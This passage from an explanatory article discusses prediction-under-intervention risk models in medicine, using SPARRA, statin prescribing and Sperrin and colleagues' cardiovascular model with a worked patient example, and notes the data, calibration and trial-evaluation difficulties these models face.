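Many researchers doubt that hospitals have the data to predict risk under a stated treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends this approach, called prediction under intervention, but says it is not always feasible. The approach needs detailed data, ideally from randomized trials, and assumptions about confounding that may hold in one hospital but not another. *Precision psychiatry*, a commentary on mental health care, adds that analysts may need repeated measurements of the treatment and of everything that influences it. Even then, they can't prove that they have measured every influence.

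The objection looks decisive for SPARRA. A GP might respond to a high score by changing a prescription, arranging a home visit or phoning the patient's daughter, and no national database records all three. There is also no trial of the mix of actions GPs take in response to a score.

It is weaker for a score that guides one or two well-studied drugs. Analysts have to model only the treatment in question, and the rest of a patient's care can remain usual care as long as the score doesn't change it. Statins fit this description well because GPs' systems record the prescriptions and large trials have measured the drugs' effect.

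Sperrin and colleagues also account for treatments that nobody records, by modelling the effect of changes in blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, however the patient achieved them. In the final version of their model, Jane's current risk is 16.88%. It would be 12.64% with statins, 15.20% if she lost enough weight to lower her body mass index by 5, and 6.22% if all three measurements reached healthy levels. This approach relies on the strong assumption that a given fall in blood pressure lowers risk by the same amount whether it comes from a tablet or from exercise.

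An earlier version of that model fixed the effects of all three measurements, and its average calibration error rose from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. The final version avoids this by making an ordinary prediction at the first visit and applying the fixed effects only to later changes. But the GP's computer must then store Jane's first measurements for as long as she uses the score. Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that updating the underlying model complicates this, because it is then unclear which visit should count as the first.

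Even a score that predicts both risks correctly might not improve care, since doctors could misread or ignore it. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend testing this with a trial comparing patients' outcomes in hospitals that use the score with outcomes in hospitals that don't.
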